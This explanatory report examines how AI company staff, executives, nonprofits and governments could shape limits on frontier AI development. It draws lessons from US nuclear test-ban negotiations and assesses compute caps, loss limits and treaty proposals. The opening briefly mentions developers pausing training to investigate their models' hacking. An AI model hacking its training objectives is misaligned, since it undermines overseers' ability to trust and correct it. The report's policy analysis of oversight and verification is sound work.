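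No report shows that Anthropic changed course because of Coxon. Coxon did affect public debate, and Senator Hawley cited warnings from people at Anthropic when he opened his inquiry into OpenAI that month. Nolan partly credits researchers' concern for both companies' earlier decision to pause some training while they investigated their models' hacking. But on 28 August OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

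### When staff strengthen the management

The largest show of staff power at any developer helped a chief executive defeat the board that supervised him. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered him a job leading a new research team, and OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. Over 730 of them had joined the threat by the time Altman returned five days later, according to Allwork.Space's *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back at the Helm of OpenAI* (2023). Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

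The staff's threat to leave was unusually believable. Fortune (2023) reported that some people had already gone to Microsoft, so the others knew they would have jobs. Altman wanted them to succeed, so signing carried little risk of punishment, and anyone who refused might have had to explain it to him later. Staff also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Staff who wanted their company to slow down would have none of these advantages.

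Staff could even prevent a pause that their executives wanted, because executives who expect a revolt may prefer never to pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that researchers angry about a pause might keep working quietly inside the company or join a rival and speed up its work. If a fifth of a developer's researchers left for a competitor during a six-month pause, the developer would fall behind even after it restarted. The post recommends warning staff early and giving them other projects or even several years of paid leave.

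### A pledge to stop work together

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggested a way for worried researchers to act without going first. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier developer made the same promise. The post didn't specify K or N. It listed seven developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stopping could mean taking leave, walking out or doing only safety work.

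The proposer wanted to first survey researchers on whether they would accept any version of the pledge. If enough would, a website would collect real names and keep them secret until the threshold was reached. Meanwhile, it would publish a count for each developer without identifying the developers. The proposal was inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt research towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

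Suppose a researcher would be willing to give up $100,000 for a three-month slowdown across the whole field, and would lose $600,000 in pay and shares if fired. Someone who stops work alone has perhaps a 50% chance of being fired. If 200 people stop at each company, the chance might fall to 10%, because firing them all would be very disruptive.

| What happens | Expected cost to the researcher | Value of the slowdown to the researcher |
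|---|---|---|
| Stops alone | $300,000 | $0 |
| Signs, but too few others sign | $0 | $0 |
| Signs, and 200 people stop at every company | $60,000 | $100,000 |

Stopping alone would be pointless, but signing the pledge is worthwhile because it requires no sacrifice until enough people have signed to make stopping worthwhile too.

It is hard to choose N, the number of signatories required at each company. A company could fire 20 people and continue, so a low threshold would give little protection, while a high one might never be reached. Because every company has to reach the threshold, the least worried workforce determines whether anyone stops work. On its first day, the July 2026 statement had 533 signatories from Anthropic but only 62 from Meta. That statement did not ask anyone to stop work, but if it had done so with a threshold of 200, Anthropic's researchers would have kept working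 because too few people at Meta had signed. A threshold also doesn't stop free-riding. If 260 people at a company would be willing to sign, any one of them can stay out and hope that 200 others sign.

A more basic problem is that a developer that lost 200 researchers for three months could move other people onto its most important project. One commenter on the post feared that progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would barely slow it. The commenter also estimated that less cautious companies were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would fail unless people at companies such as xAI joined. The proposer thought that developers still needed their researchers but agreed that the opportunity might be closing.

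Companies could also retaliate, because once the website published the names, each would know whom to dismiss and whom to buy off. Offering 60 of its 200 signatories $1 million each to come back would cost a company $60 million, less than the hundreds of millions or more that training a single model can cost, according to the Brookings essay. The signatories' promise would not be legally binding. Those on work visas would risk having to leave the country, and the proposer thought Chinese researchers might face consequences worse than losing a job.

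Verification is difficult both before and after the walkout. The website has to check that signatories work at a developer, but the obvious way is to email their work address, and the employer can read that message. The proposer knew of no risk-free alternative. OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofits, so a court might also order the organisers to hand over the list of signatories. After the walkout, someone would have to check that people who said they were doing only safety work were not improving the next model, which is hard because the two kinds of work overlap.

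In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a version of such contracts that pays people who sign if too few others do. This makes signing attractive even to people who expect the pledge to fail, but payments large enough to interest AI researchers would cost a lot. The LessWrong proposer hoped that even a failed pledge would help by showing governments that they could not rely on researchers to restrain the industry. Company lobbyists would more likely present a failure as proof that researchers were not very worried.

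### Is this power shrinking?

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI is preparing to do the same. Outside shareholders' shares will then lose value if a dispute with staff delays a product. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was already reorganising with its share sale in mind. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Brockman was building a new leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

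A stock market listing does not by itself end staff power. Google's shares have traded publicly since 2004, and its staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026. Anthropic's co-founders will keep about half the votes, so outside shareholders could complain but not easily take control. A listing also makes it easier for staff to leave, because it lets them sell shares they previously could not. After selling some, an engineer might live for years without a salary.

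Nonprofits may gain more from the listings than staff do. Nonprofits can buy shares, propose resolutions and question executives at annual meetings, even if the founders can outvote them. Both companies must also describe their risks to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading. Outsiders can compare these risk disclosures with what the companies tell Congress.

Automation is a greater threat to staff power. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A strike would put less pressure on a company if AI systems could continue a quarter of the work, and less still if they could continue most of it. Junior researchers would lose their bargaining power first.

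The people who remain could become more powerful, however. Suppose AI systems take over nine of the ten steps in developing a model, and 50 people do the last one, deciding which experiments to run and whether to trust the results. If no model can be finished without them, their refusal would stop all of the work. Fifty people can also organise more easily than a thousand, and if Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned, they might be more willing to organise.

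They would also be cheaper to keep. Paying 50 people $15 million each would cost $750 million, less than 0.04% of the nearly $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic reportedly hoped to list. The argument fails once AI systems can do the last step tolerably well, since a company in a race might accept worse supervision for a few months rather than give in. Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

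## What did insiders and outsiders do in the nuclear test-ban talks?

Staff at AI companies have leverage because few other people can do their work. Governments that wanted to ban nuclear tests similarly depended on bomb designers, who best understood the drawbacks of a ban. The United States negotiated over a ban on and off from 1958 to 1996. The insiders were physicists at its weapons laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. The outsiders were campaigners, nonprofits and university scientists, some of whom had once built bombs.

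Two questions came up in every round: whether another country could test in secret, and whether the United States could still trust its own weapons if it stopped testing.

### Fallout, clean bombs and big holes

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world. By the mid-1950s, according to the National Academies, public opposition to testing had become a significant political force. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop the tests, and in January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. He later refused a Senate subcommittee's demand for the names of the people who had helped him collect the signatures.

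Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had founded Livermore, had easier access to people in power. On 24 June 1957 they met President Eisenhower and argued that further tests would lead to weapons with almost no fallout. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, but nobody has ever built one. Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, part of the source notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, record that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was unconvinced and urged Eisenhower not to reverse his position on a test ban.

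The laboratories' other argument, about secret tests, lasted longer. In August 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva on a "workable and effective control system" for detecting violations, as quoted by the United Nations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing and started negotiating. But new American data showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed.

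Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, found a further problem in 1959. He calculated that a bomb set off inside a large enough cavity would shake the ground perhaps 300 times less. An explosion of 5 kilotons (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT) would look like one of about 17 tons. An experiment in 1966 suggested a factor of about 70, so the same explosion would look like one of about 70 tons. A country cheating this way would need a cavity some 85 metres across, far underground, and would have to dispose of the rock unnoticed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, had to explain the theory to Soviet scientists. He later wrote that this embarrassed him, because it implied that the United States expected them to cheat on a huge scale.

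Latter's physics was sound, but a president could not use it to judge how likely the Soviet Union was to dig such a hole. It made on-site inspections seem more necessary, and the talks stalled over them. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's own history, ACDA (2025), in April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

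The three governments therefore signed a narrower treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could mostly detect from outside the testing country, but it did not ban underground tests. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) attributes this omission to the disagreement about verification.

Campaigners deserve some credit for the treaty because they had made fallout politically damaging. They also had evidence from outside the weapons laboratories. A citizens' group in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth, and in 1961 its researchers reported in *Science* that the teeth contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive component of fallout. But campaigners had no comparable way to measure a secret underground explosion or a warhead's reliability.

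The treaty largely ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests, but it did little to slow the arms race. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop weapons, by making underground tests routine. Most of the thousand or so American tests came after the treaty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had warned President Kennedy that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would do less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than a ban on all tests.

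The insiders had never been unanimous. In the Senate hearings on the treaty, the director of Los Alamos supported it, while the director of Livermore opposed it. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how elite physicists who advised the government used their influence to secure arms control. Many of them had worked on the first atomic bombs, so they could argue with Teller about the physics as equals, which most of Pauling's signatories could not.

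### President Carter's shrinking treaty

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 wanting to ban all nuclear tests indefinitely. In a Columbia University thesis, Leonard (2017) reconstructed the negotiations from declassified papers. At first the main obstacle was that the Soviet Union wanted an exception for "peaceful" explosions, which it used for engineering. In November 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend those too. Over the next year, the United States retreated from its own proposal.

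| Date | Length of the ban | Explosions the US wanted to allow | After the ban expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Indefinite, with a right to withdraw | None | Not applicable |
| May 1978 | Five years | None in the kiloton range | Limited tests, unless a programme of other checks kept the weapons reliable |
| Summer 1978 | Three years | Scientific experiments below 100 pounds | Tests, unless other checks made them unnecessary |

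The last row comes from *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* (Brzezinski, 1978), which Carter marked "ok". The directive also cut the number of seismic stations the United States would require on Soviet territory from fifteen to ten, which would have made the shorter ban harder to verify.

The laboratory directors' advice is prominent in the records of this retreat. At a White House meeting in May 1978, General David Jones said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* gives two reasons, doubts about verification and the directors' opinion that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. Jones conceded that the directors had been commenting on an indefinite ban.

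Carter and James Callaghan, the British prime minister, were sceptical of the experts. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978) records their telephone call that April, in which Callaghan said he would "need a lot of convincing" that a ban should allow some explosions. Carter replied that tests during the treaty would undermine its basic purpose. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance later asked Carter why the laboratories hadn't routinely tested weapons from the stockpile if such tests were so critical, and pointed out that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode.

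Each time Carter made a concession, the ban's opponents asked for another. After Carter accepted a five-year limit but ruled out kiloton tests, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger argued that the choice between three years and five was now the crucial one, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Carter then agreed to three. In August Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programmes, told Congress that the department would support a three-year ban if the United States automatically resumed testing afterwards. Kerr became director of Los Alamos the following year.

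Schlesinger had also passed on the directors' views to the White House. In his covering note, *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant* (1978), he wrote that a three-year ban was preferable because it would delay the loss of the ability to design weapons, though he thought it would still be hard to persuade good people to stay. He rated the chance of a serious defect in the weapons during the ban as "low". The case for a shorter ban was therefore partly about keeping the laboratories' staff. This was a real concern, since a country that might need to fix a bomb in ten years has to keep people who can do it, but the head of any laboratory would want to keep staff anyway.

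Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, claimed much more influence than these papers show. In an interview with Mulkin in *The View from San Diego*, he said that he and Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, had met Carter for almost two hours. He had "no question" that they had "turned Carter around" and stopped him from introducing the ban. As evidence, he said they had made many enemies on the other side.

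The sequence of events supports a weaker claim. Carter gave up on an indefinite ban in May, apparently before he met the two directors, and the British had also proposed a fixed term. Carter kept negotiating until he left office. Burr credits the laboratory directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs together with cutting the term to three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* attributes the failure to conclude a treaty only partly to opposition inside the administration.

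Carter's political advisers also wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, before it considered a test ban that his own officials would criticise. In December 1979, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Herbert York, Carter's chief negotiator on the ban, said that after the invasion "all was lost". The retreat to three years had also weakened India's support. Its prime minister had been willing to join a five-year ban, but when he read that the ban might last only three years and allow small tests, he told Carter he doubted that India could sign.

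Outsiders did challenge the laboratories. In June 1978 the Federation of American Scientists backed the five-year ban and disputed the argument about reliability (FAS 1978). In August two retired leaders of Los Alamos and the physicist Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing. They were credible, but Carter had already settled on a three-year ban. According to Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, the debate had moved from whether the United States could verify a ban to whether its weapons would stay reliable. That made it harder for outsiders to contribute, because information about the condition of warheads was secret, whereas anyone with a seismometer could study earthquakes.

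### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental nonprofit, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country, so that it could collect its own evidence. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes an effort to show that verification was not an obstacle to a ban. The Reagan administration said a complete ban was a long-term goal but not in the US interest at the time.

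The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported in July that scientists from the University of California, San Diego, had installed about a dozen instruments near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. This was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. A nonprofit had set it up within seven weeks of signing an agreement, after American diplomats had spent years arguing with Moscow about stations on Soviet soil.

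The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to help, since it had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. It told the Communist Party's propaganda department to promote the project. But NRDC could take measurements only when its hosts allowed it, and when Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans reportedly had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

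The stations still produced useful science. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the instruments were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock. The rock mattered because the United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the agreed 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion from the strength of its waves. Kazakhstan's hard rock carries waves better than Nevada's, so a formula based on Nevada could make a Soviet test look more than twice as large as it was.

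More data could also clear up a false alarm. On 1 August 1986, during the Soviet pause in testing, seismometers recorded a tremor near another Soviet test site, in an area with few earthquakes. Smith explains in *Geosciences* that recordings from the surrounding region were not enough to identify it, but recordings from further away showed it was an earthquake.

The three stations could not rule out a muffled explosion elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine argue that some of the ban's opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw in the whole method. Paine was not neutral, since he later worked for NRDC, but the two governments did measure a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites in 1988 and agree on new ways to verify the 150-kiloton limit in 1990. NRDC had shown that such visits were possible, though Mikhail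 Gorbachev's wider opening to the West may have led to them anyway.

### Why Clinton chose zero

In 1992 Congress shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted more nuclear tests. Under Carter, Defence Secretary Harold Brown had observed that announcing a plan to resume testing would require supporters of a longer ban to justify extending it. The 1992 law allowed at most 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, and only to fix specific safety or reliability problems. Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) explains that the three weapons laboratories (the third is Sandia, which designs the electronics) therefore had to advise whether any tests were necessary. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since September 1992.

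When negotiations on a worldwide ban began, the nuclear powers disagreed about how large an explosion it should allow. According to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, the United States wanted to allow only four or five pounds of TNT, while Russia and France wanted 10 to 200 tons. Some people in Washington wanted to allow 500 tons.

The government asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on secret matters, whether small nuclear tests were useful. The panel, which also included veteran weapons designers from the laboratories, examined each type of weapon the United States planned to keep. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) concluded that the country could have high confidence in all of them, based on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests.

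They then considered what a test of each size could add. A modern bomb starts with a fission explosion, which designers "boost" by adding a gas that undergoes fusion. If the boosting fails, the bomb may be far too weak.

| Size of test | What it could show | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether an accidental detonation would set off a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need |
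| Up to 100 tons | How fission begins before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | Useful only if tests continue indefinitely |
| Over about 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a serious fault works | Not expected to be needed; the US could withdraw from the treaty |

The panel's most important argument was against the 500-ton option, which was the most tempting. A few such tests would improve scientists' theories but would not show whether a part remade in 2015 still worked. To find that out, the laboratories would have to keep testing remade weapons, and the treaty would no longer be a ban. Smaller tests would teach scientists too little to justify an exception. The panel found a permanent ban acceptable, provided the country kept paying to maintain its weapons and could leave the treaty if its supreme national interests required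 it.

This also helped with verification. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* objected that nobody could verify whether another country had set off a very small explosion, and noted that even JASON thought monitoring a very low limit would require on-site cooperation. The objection was correct, but secret tests matter less if the country conducting them learns little. However, the panel had studied only American weapons, and a country with less experience might learn more from a small explosion.

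NRDC had studied the same question a few months earlier. In *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, Cochran and Paine (1995) thanked several weapons experts for their views, including Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had long disputed his managers' case for testing. Another Livermore physicist, DeWitt (1983), had publicly challenged the laboratories' claim that they only presented policymakers with scientific truth. Dissenting laboratory staff helped outsiders ask better questions.

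JASON finished its summary on 3 August 1995. The next day a senator quoted it selectively in support of $50 million for very small tests, and the Energy Department released the whole summary. On 11 August President Clinton announced that he would seek a "true zero yield" ban. JASON's findings made this position easier to defend, but they weren't the only cause. France had just come out in favour of zero. The laboratory directors still influenced the terms, but this time they accepted a permanent ban, assuring Clinton that they could maintain the weapons without testing if the government paid for a large programme of experiments and computer simulation.

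Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, well short of the 67 votes in favour needed for approval. Garwin, in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security*, thought its supporters had been "outfoxed" because they had only 11 days' notice of the vote. Burr adds that the laboratories had given it lukewarm support at best. The treaty has never entered into force, and the argument about secret tests continues. In late 2025 Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly and called for new American tests.

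### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In each round, presidents offered roughly what insiders said the country could verify or safely give up. Outsiders had the most effect when they could check those claims by testing baby teeth, using seismometers or, in JASON's case, reading secret files. This pattern doesn't always hold, since SALT II and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan probably mattered more in the end than anything Agnew told Carter. AI also differs from nuclear testing in ways that change what insiders and outsiders can do.

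Agnew himself noticed one of the differences. After Los Alamos he ran a nuclear power company, and he told Mulkin that officials now regarded him as "more suspect" because he might gain something. At a national laboratory, he said, "you have good credibility" because everyone knows you have nothing personal to gain. He was too generous to the laboratories, which had budgets and jobs to protect. But they had no shareholders, whereas staff at many AI companies own shares in their employer.

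Private ownership also makes independent review harder. The US government owned its laboratories' data, so it could show JASON the details of every weapon and tell the laboratories to justify each further test. METR needs the companies' consent, so its position is closer to NRDC's in Kazakhstan than to JASON's. NRDC, however, did not depend entirely on consent, because seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground explosion without the cooperation of the government responsible.

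A training run has no equivalent of a nuclear test's seismic signal. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and produces heat that satellites can detect, but neither reveals whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have proposed ways to tell, but rival governments have not yet relied on them in a treaty. Computing power is also a less stable measure than explosive yield. A kiloton meant the same in 1995 as in 1963, but as algorithms become more efficient, the same number of operations can produce a more capable model. Even if governments could monitor a compute limit perfectly, they would therefore learn less about the danger than they can learn about a bomb from a seismometer.

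The most encouraging difference is that many AI insiders, including the signatories of the July 2026 statement, want limits to be possible, whereas the laboratory directors told Carter in 1978 what he could not safely give up. If insiders' claims determine which terms are acceptable, AI staff could widen the range.

The closest counterparts to the laboratory directors, Agnew and Batzel, are AI companies' chief executives. Ordinary staff are more like Kidder and DeWitt, whose dissent did not stop their directors from speaking for the laboratories. The employees who signed in July also asked for something general. Weapons scientists objected most effectively once a treaty had numbers in it, such as five years or 500 tons, because they could then explain what work it would prevent. Anthropic's draft bill was likewise much weaker than its general call for a way to pause AI development. Nobody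 has yet asked the July signatories which of their own projects they would give up.

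## What does each group bring to talks on compute limits or pacing?

An agreement to limit AI development would have to specify which projects developers must stop or slow down, how compliance will be checked, what happens to a company that cheats and when the limits end. Staff, executives, nonprofits and governments each control part of what negotiators would need to settle these terms.

| What the agreement must settle | Staff | Executives | Nonprofits | Governments |
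|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Know how a developer could game a measure | Choose which internal figures to release | Compare measures across companies | Write the measure into law |
| The threshold | Know how large past training runs were | Can withhold figures or bargain for a high threshold | Can draft thresholds from public estimates | Set it |
| Whom it binds | Can press their employer to join | Can commit one company | Can argue for covering companies that refuse | Can bind companies that refuse, and negotiate with other countries |
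| Verification | Can report cheating | Can admit inspectors or keep them out | Can supply evaluators | Can compel access and track chips |
| Penalties | Can resign or refuse to work | Can accept penalties in a contract | Can publicise breaches | Can fine companies or block releases |
| Lifting the limits | Can judge whether safety research has caught up | Can press for an early end, since their companies gain from one | Can review the evidence and object | Decide |

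Executives can commit a company that is willing to slow down, but only a government can bind one that is unwilling. Staff and nonprofits cannot sign or veto an agreement, so they mostly bring knowledge. It is most useful when negotiators choose what to measure and where to set the threshold, because a bad choice there can make the rest of the agreement pointless.

### How fast would a compute cap go out of date?

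The most familiar proposal is to cap the number of operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this approach because operations are relatively easy to define and measure. But the same number of operations produces a better model each year.

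*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier work suggested. At that rate, t years after an agreement is signed, a fixed cap of C operations would allow the same capability as C × 6^t operations did at signing. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the cap to C ÷ 6^t by year t.

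| Time since signing | What a fixed cap of 10^26 permits, in operations at signing-day efficiency | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 36 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 216 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A shrinking cap is also harder to police. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, which is hard to hide. After two years inspectors would have to look for runs on 900 chips, and after three years for runs on 150, which many universities and ordinary companies could own.

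The estimate of yearly efficiency gains matters as much as the starting cap. If negotiators assume efficiency grows sixfold a year and it actually grows tenfold, they will cut the cap by a factor of 36 over two years while efficiency rises a hundredfold. The largest legal model could then be as capable as one that would originally have needed 2.8 times the starting cap.

Growth may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. If algorithmic efficiency alone had sped up that much, it would now rise 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. METR's uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, would correspond to a yearly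 rise of between tenfold and 216-fold. These figures are probably too high, since capabilities also improve for other reasons, but a cap written in 2026 could still become obsolete quickly.

A cap might itself slow these gains, because researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works. Nobody outside the developers has good data on how much they depend on such experiments.

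### Figures that only insiders have

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released some of the missing data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. If a cap of 10^26 operations had taken effect in January, it would therefore have allowed most of those models. California's vetoed SB 1047, which applied only above the same figure, would not have covered them either.

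An outside negotiator who relied on public estimates could easily set a useless limit. Suppose outsiders think a developer's best model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train when it really took 8 × 10^25. To halve the size of training runs, they propose a cap of 2 × 10^26. The developer can accept, look cooperative and still train its next model with 2.5 times as much compute as the last.

Kaplan is an executive and could decide to publish the figure. An engineer who released it without permission would risk dismissal, and whistleblower laws would probably not help, because the figure is not evidence of a crime or immediate danger. Staff could therefore bring their most useful facts to talks on compute limits only if their employers or a law allowed it.

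Negotiators would also need to check what executives tell them. A developer that opposes a cap has a reason to overstate the size of its past training runs before negotiators set a threshold, and to understate new ones afterwards. Even an accurate figure can help the company's case if it shows that the developer needs little compute, because a compute cap then seems pointless. Kaplan didn't go that far, and still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

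METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to an independent check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a negotiator who reads only the conclusions can't tell whether another expert would have reached them.

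Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and supporters of pacing should share it, because publishing a more efficient training method would help everyone get round a compute cap. Governments could address it by letting cleared experts read the evidence in secret, as the United States did when it showed JASON its nuclear weapons data.

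Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers routinely report how they divide their compute, how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic says evaluators from several organisations will monitor these figures at its offices. A negotiator would need the same figures from every developer, but Anthropic can publish only its own.

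### Measures that don't count operations

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers would agree on a series of progressively lower loss levels, and each developer would promise not to go below the next level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

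A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because more efficient algorithms don't weaken it. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the limit with a sixth of the operations, the developer still has to stop there. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and welcomed the idea, but warned that a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within its loss limit and still make a model much more capable.

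Only a developer can measure the loss of a model it hasn't released. To compare their results, the companies would have to use the same test text, and an outsider would have to keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it. An independent organisation could hold the text, provided the companies let it run the test.

State Senator Josh Becker proposed a different limit in California in early December. His bill, SB 27, would cap the percentage of its compute that a very large developer may use for frontier research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that frontier research includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047.

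A percentage cap on research compute doesn't limit the total amount. A developer allowed to use 40% of its compute for research can double that research by doubling its compute. SB 27 adds a delay, during which a developer may test a new model or sell access to it but may not use it to automate research. If the delay were 90 days, the company's AI researchers would work with the previous model during that time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill could also lead to direct limits on how fast capabilities advance, which the government would adjust over time.

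Nonprofits are responsible for much of this bill. The Secure AI Project co-sponsors it, and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has advised the Secure AI Project on it. The bill is evidence that outsiders can draft detailed limits without the companies' private data, though some of their numbers may be bad guesses.

### Three independent proposals and Anthropic's plan

Nonprofits and independent researchers had been writing treaty texts for years before executives asked for talks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and noted that few people had tried to draft anything concrete. MIRI's 2025 draft is more detailed and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the cap in the calculation above.

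If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, developers would need only 10^24 operations after about two and a half years to do what took 10^26 when the agreement was signed. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. It bans further training of more than 10^23 operations on models that predate the agreement, because people have already downloaded many of them. Governments couldn't recall those copies, but they might stop anyone from improving them much.

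Restricting research is harder than restricting chips, because an inspector can count the chips in a building, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads. Colleagues are the most likely to notice a forbidden project, so a treaty restricting research would rely heavily on staff to report one. It would also forbid many of those staff from doing their current work, and the July 2026 statement by developers' employees did not ask them to accept that.

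Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers" but that people had to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

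The plan in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* begins with a temporary pause, in which each country would declare its computing infrastructure and all new training runs would stop while negotiations continued. Data centres could keep running existing models, and inspectors would check that they did nothing else. One way to check would be to restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less data exchange. This would work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

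Plan A's supporters object to a permanent halt, which they call Plan S, because they expect it to collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the powers are worse. They also think that the longer a halt lasts, the more likely it is that somebody secretly builds superintelligence. Both objections apply to some extent to Plan A's own pause. To address them, the plan would use the pause to negotiate a system in which development continues under supervision, so that governments have less reason to leave or cheat.

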